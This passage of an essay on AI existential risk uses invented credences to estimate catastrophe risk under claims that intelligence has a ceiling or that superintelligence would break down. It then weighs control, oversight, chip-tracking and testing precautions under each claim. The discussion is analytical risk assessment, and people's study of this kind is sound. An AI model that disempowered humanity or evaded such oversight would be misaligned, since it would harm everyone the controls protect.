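We can also calculate the effect of both claims directly. The numbers in this example are invented, and a catastrophe means AI disempowers humanity or kills most people. The two claims can't both be true, so the credences (degrees of belief) in the three cases add up to 100 per cent.

| | Credence | Risk of catastrophe if true | Contribution to the total |
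|---|---|---|---|
| Near-maximum claim | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Instability claim | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70% | 10% | 7.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.8% |

A 10 per cent chance of "neither" leaves a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if superintelligence is possible. This is compatible with Grace's conclusion that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

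The 8 per cent for the instability claim could come from doubt about the order of events. Suppose the breakdown has a 25 per cent chance of coming early enough and being harmless, which would cut the risk to 2 per cent, and that the risk otherwise stays at 10 per cent. The average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10, which is 8 per cent.

The next table keeps the three risks the same and changes only the credences.

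| Near-maximum claim | Instability claim | Neither | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 2.7% |

Tripling the credence in the instability claim lowers the overall risk by less than one percentage point. The near-maximum claim makes a bigger difference, but only because human-level AI is assumed to be fairly safe in this example. If human-level systems were numerous enough to raise the risk they pose from 2 to 8 per cent, someone with 90 per cent credence in the near-maximum claim would still put the overall risk at 8.1 per cent.

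AI risk could be higher if the instability claim is true. If accidents with erratic systems brought the risk in that case to 12 per cent, the original credences would give a total risk of 9.6 per cent, and anyone who became more confident of the claim would have to raise their estimate.

### Which precautions could wait

Money spent on precautions against one danger can't be spent on others, and delaying AI also delays medicines and other benefits. It would therefore be unreasonable to ask someone who is confident of either claim to support every precaution equally. The table shows how each claim would change the importance of some common precautions.

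| Precaution | If the near-maximum claim is true | If the instability claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling minds far above ours | Unnecessary | Less urgent only if such minds would break down before they became dangerous |
| Preparing for a sudden rise to superintelligence | Much less urgent | Still needed for the rise up to the breakdown |
| Having people check AI plans | More likely to work | Still needed |
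| Tracking advanced chips and large numbers of AI copies | More important | Still needed |
| Preventing theft and misuse of AI | Still needed | Still needed |
| Testing each increase in capability before using it | Still needed | More important |
| Keeping essential services able to run without AI | Still needed | More important |

Someone who believes the near-maximum claim has good reasons to relax about superintelligence. If the claim is true, nobody needs a way to control minds whose reasoning is beyond human understanding, and experts with enough time could probably follow an AI's plans. They may not get enough time, because 42 million engineers' worth of work is far more than people could read. Some of the money now spent on superintelligence would therefore do more good paying for better tools for checking AI work, or for protection against misuse.

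If intelligence has a ceiling, limits on computing power would become more important, because an AI's advantage would come mainly from speed and numbers. Cappelen and colleagues note that the chips needed to train large models are scarce and very hard to manufacture, and that there are promising proposals for monitoring how people use them. They also say that we would need to do very little if AI reached a technical plateau, and that safety researchers could then turn to less dramatic problems such as misinformation. The near-maximum claim alone doesn't justify relaxing that much.

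The instability claim is less reassuring. People who accept it can worry less about a superintelligence that rules the world for thousands of years, since no such mind would last. But they should take more care with the first systems that approach the point of breakdown, especially if those systems control anything people can't do without.

Even someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible may have reason to support precautions against it. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent if neither claim is true, and would do nothing otherwise. For someone who is 70 per cent confident that neither claim is true, the programme lowers the overall risk by 1.4 percentage points. At 30 per cent confidence the reduction is 0.6 points, which could still be well worth the cost. At 5 per cent it is only 0.1 points, and a sceptic could reasonably argue that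 the money would do more good elsewhere.
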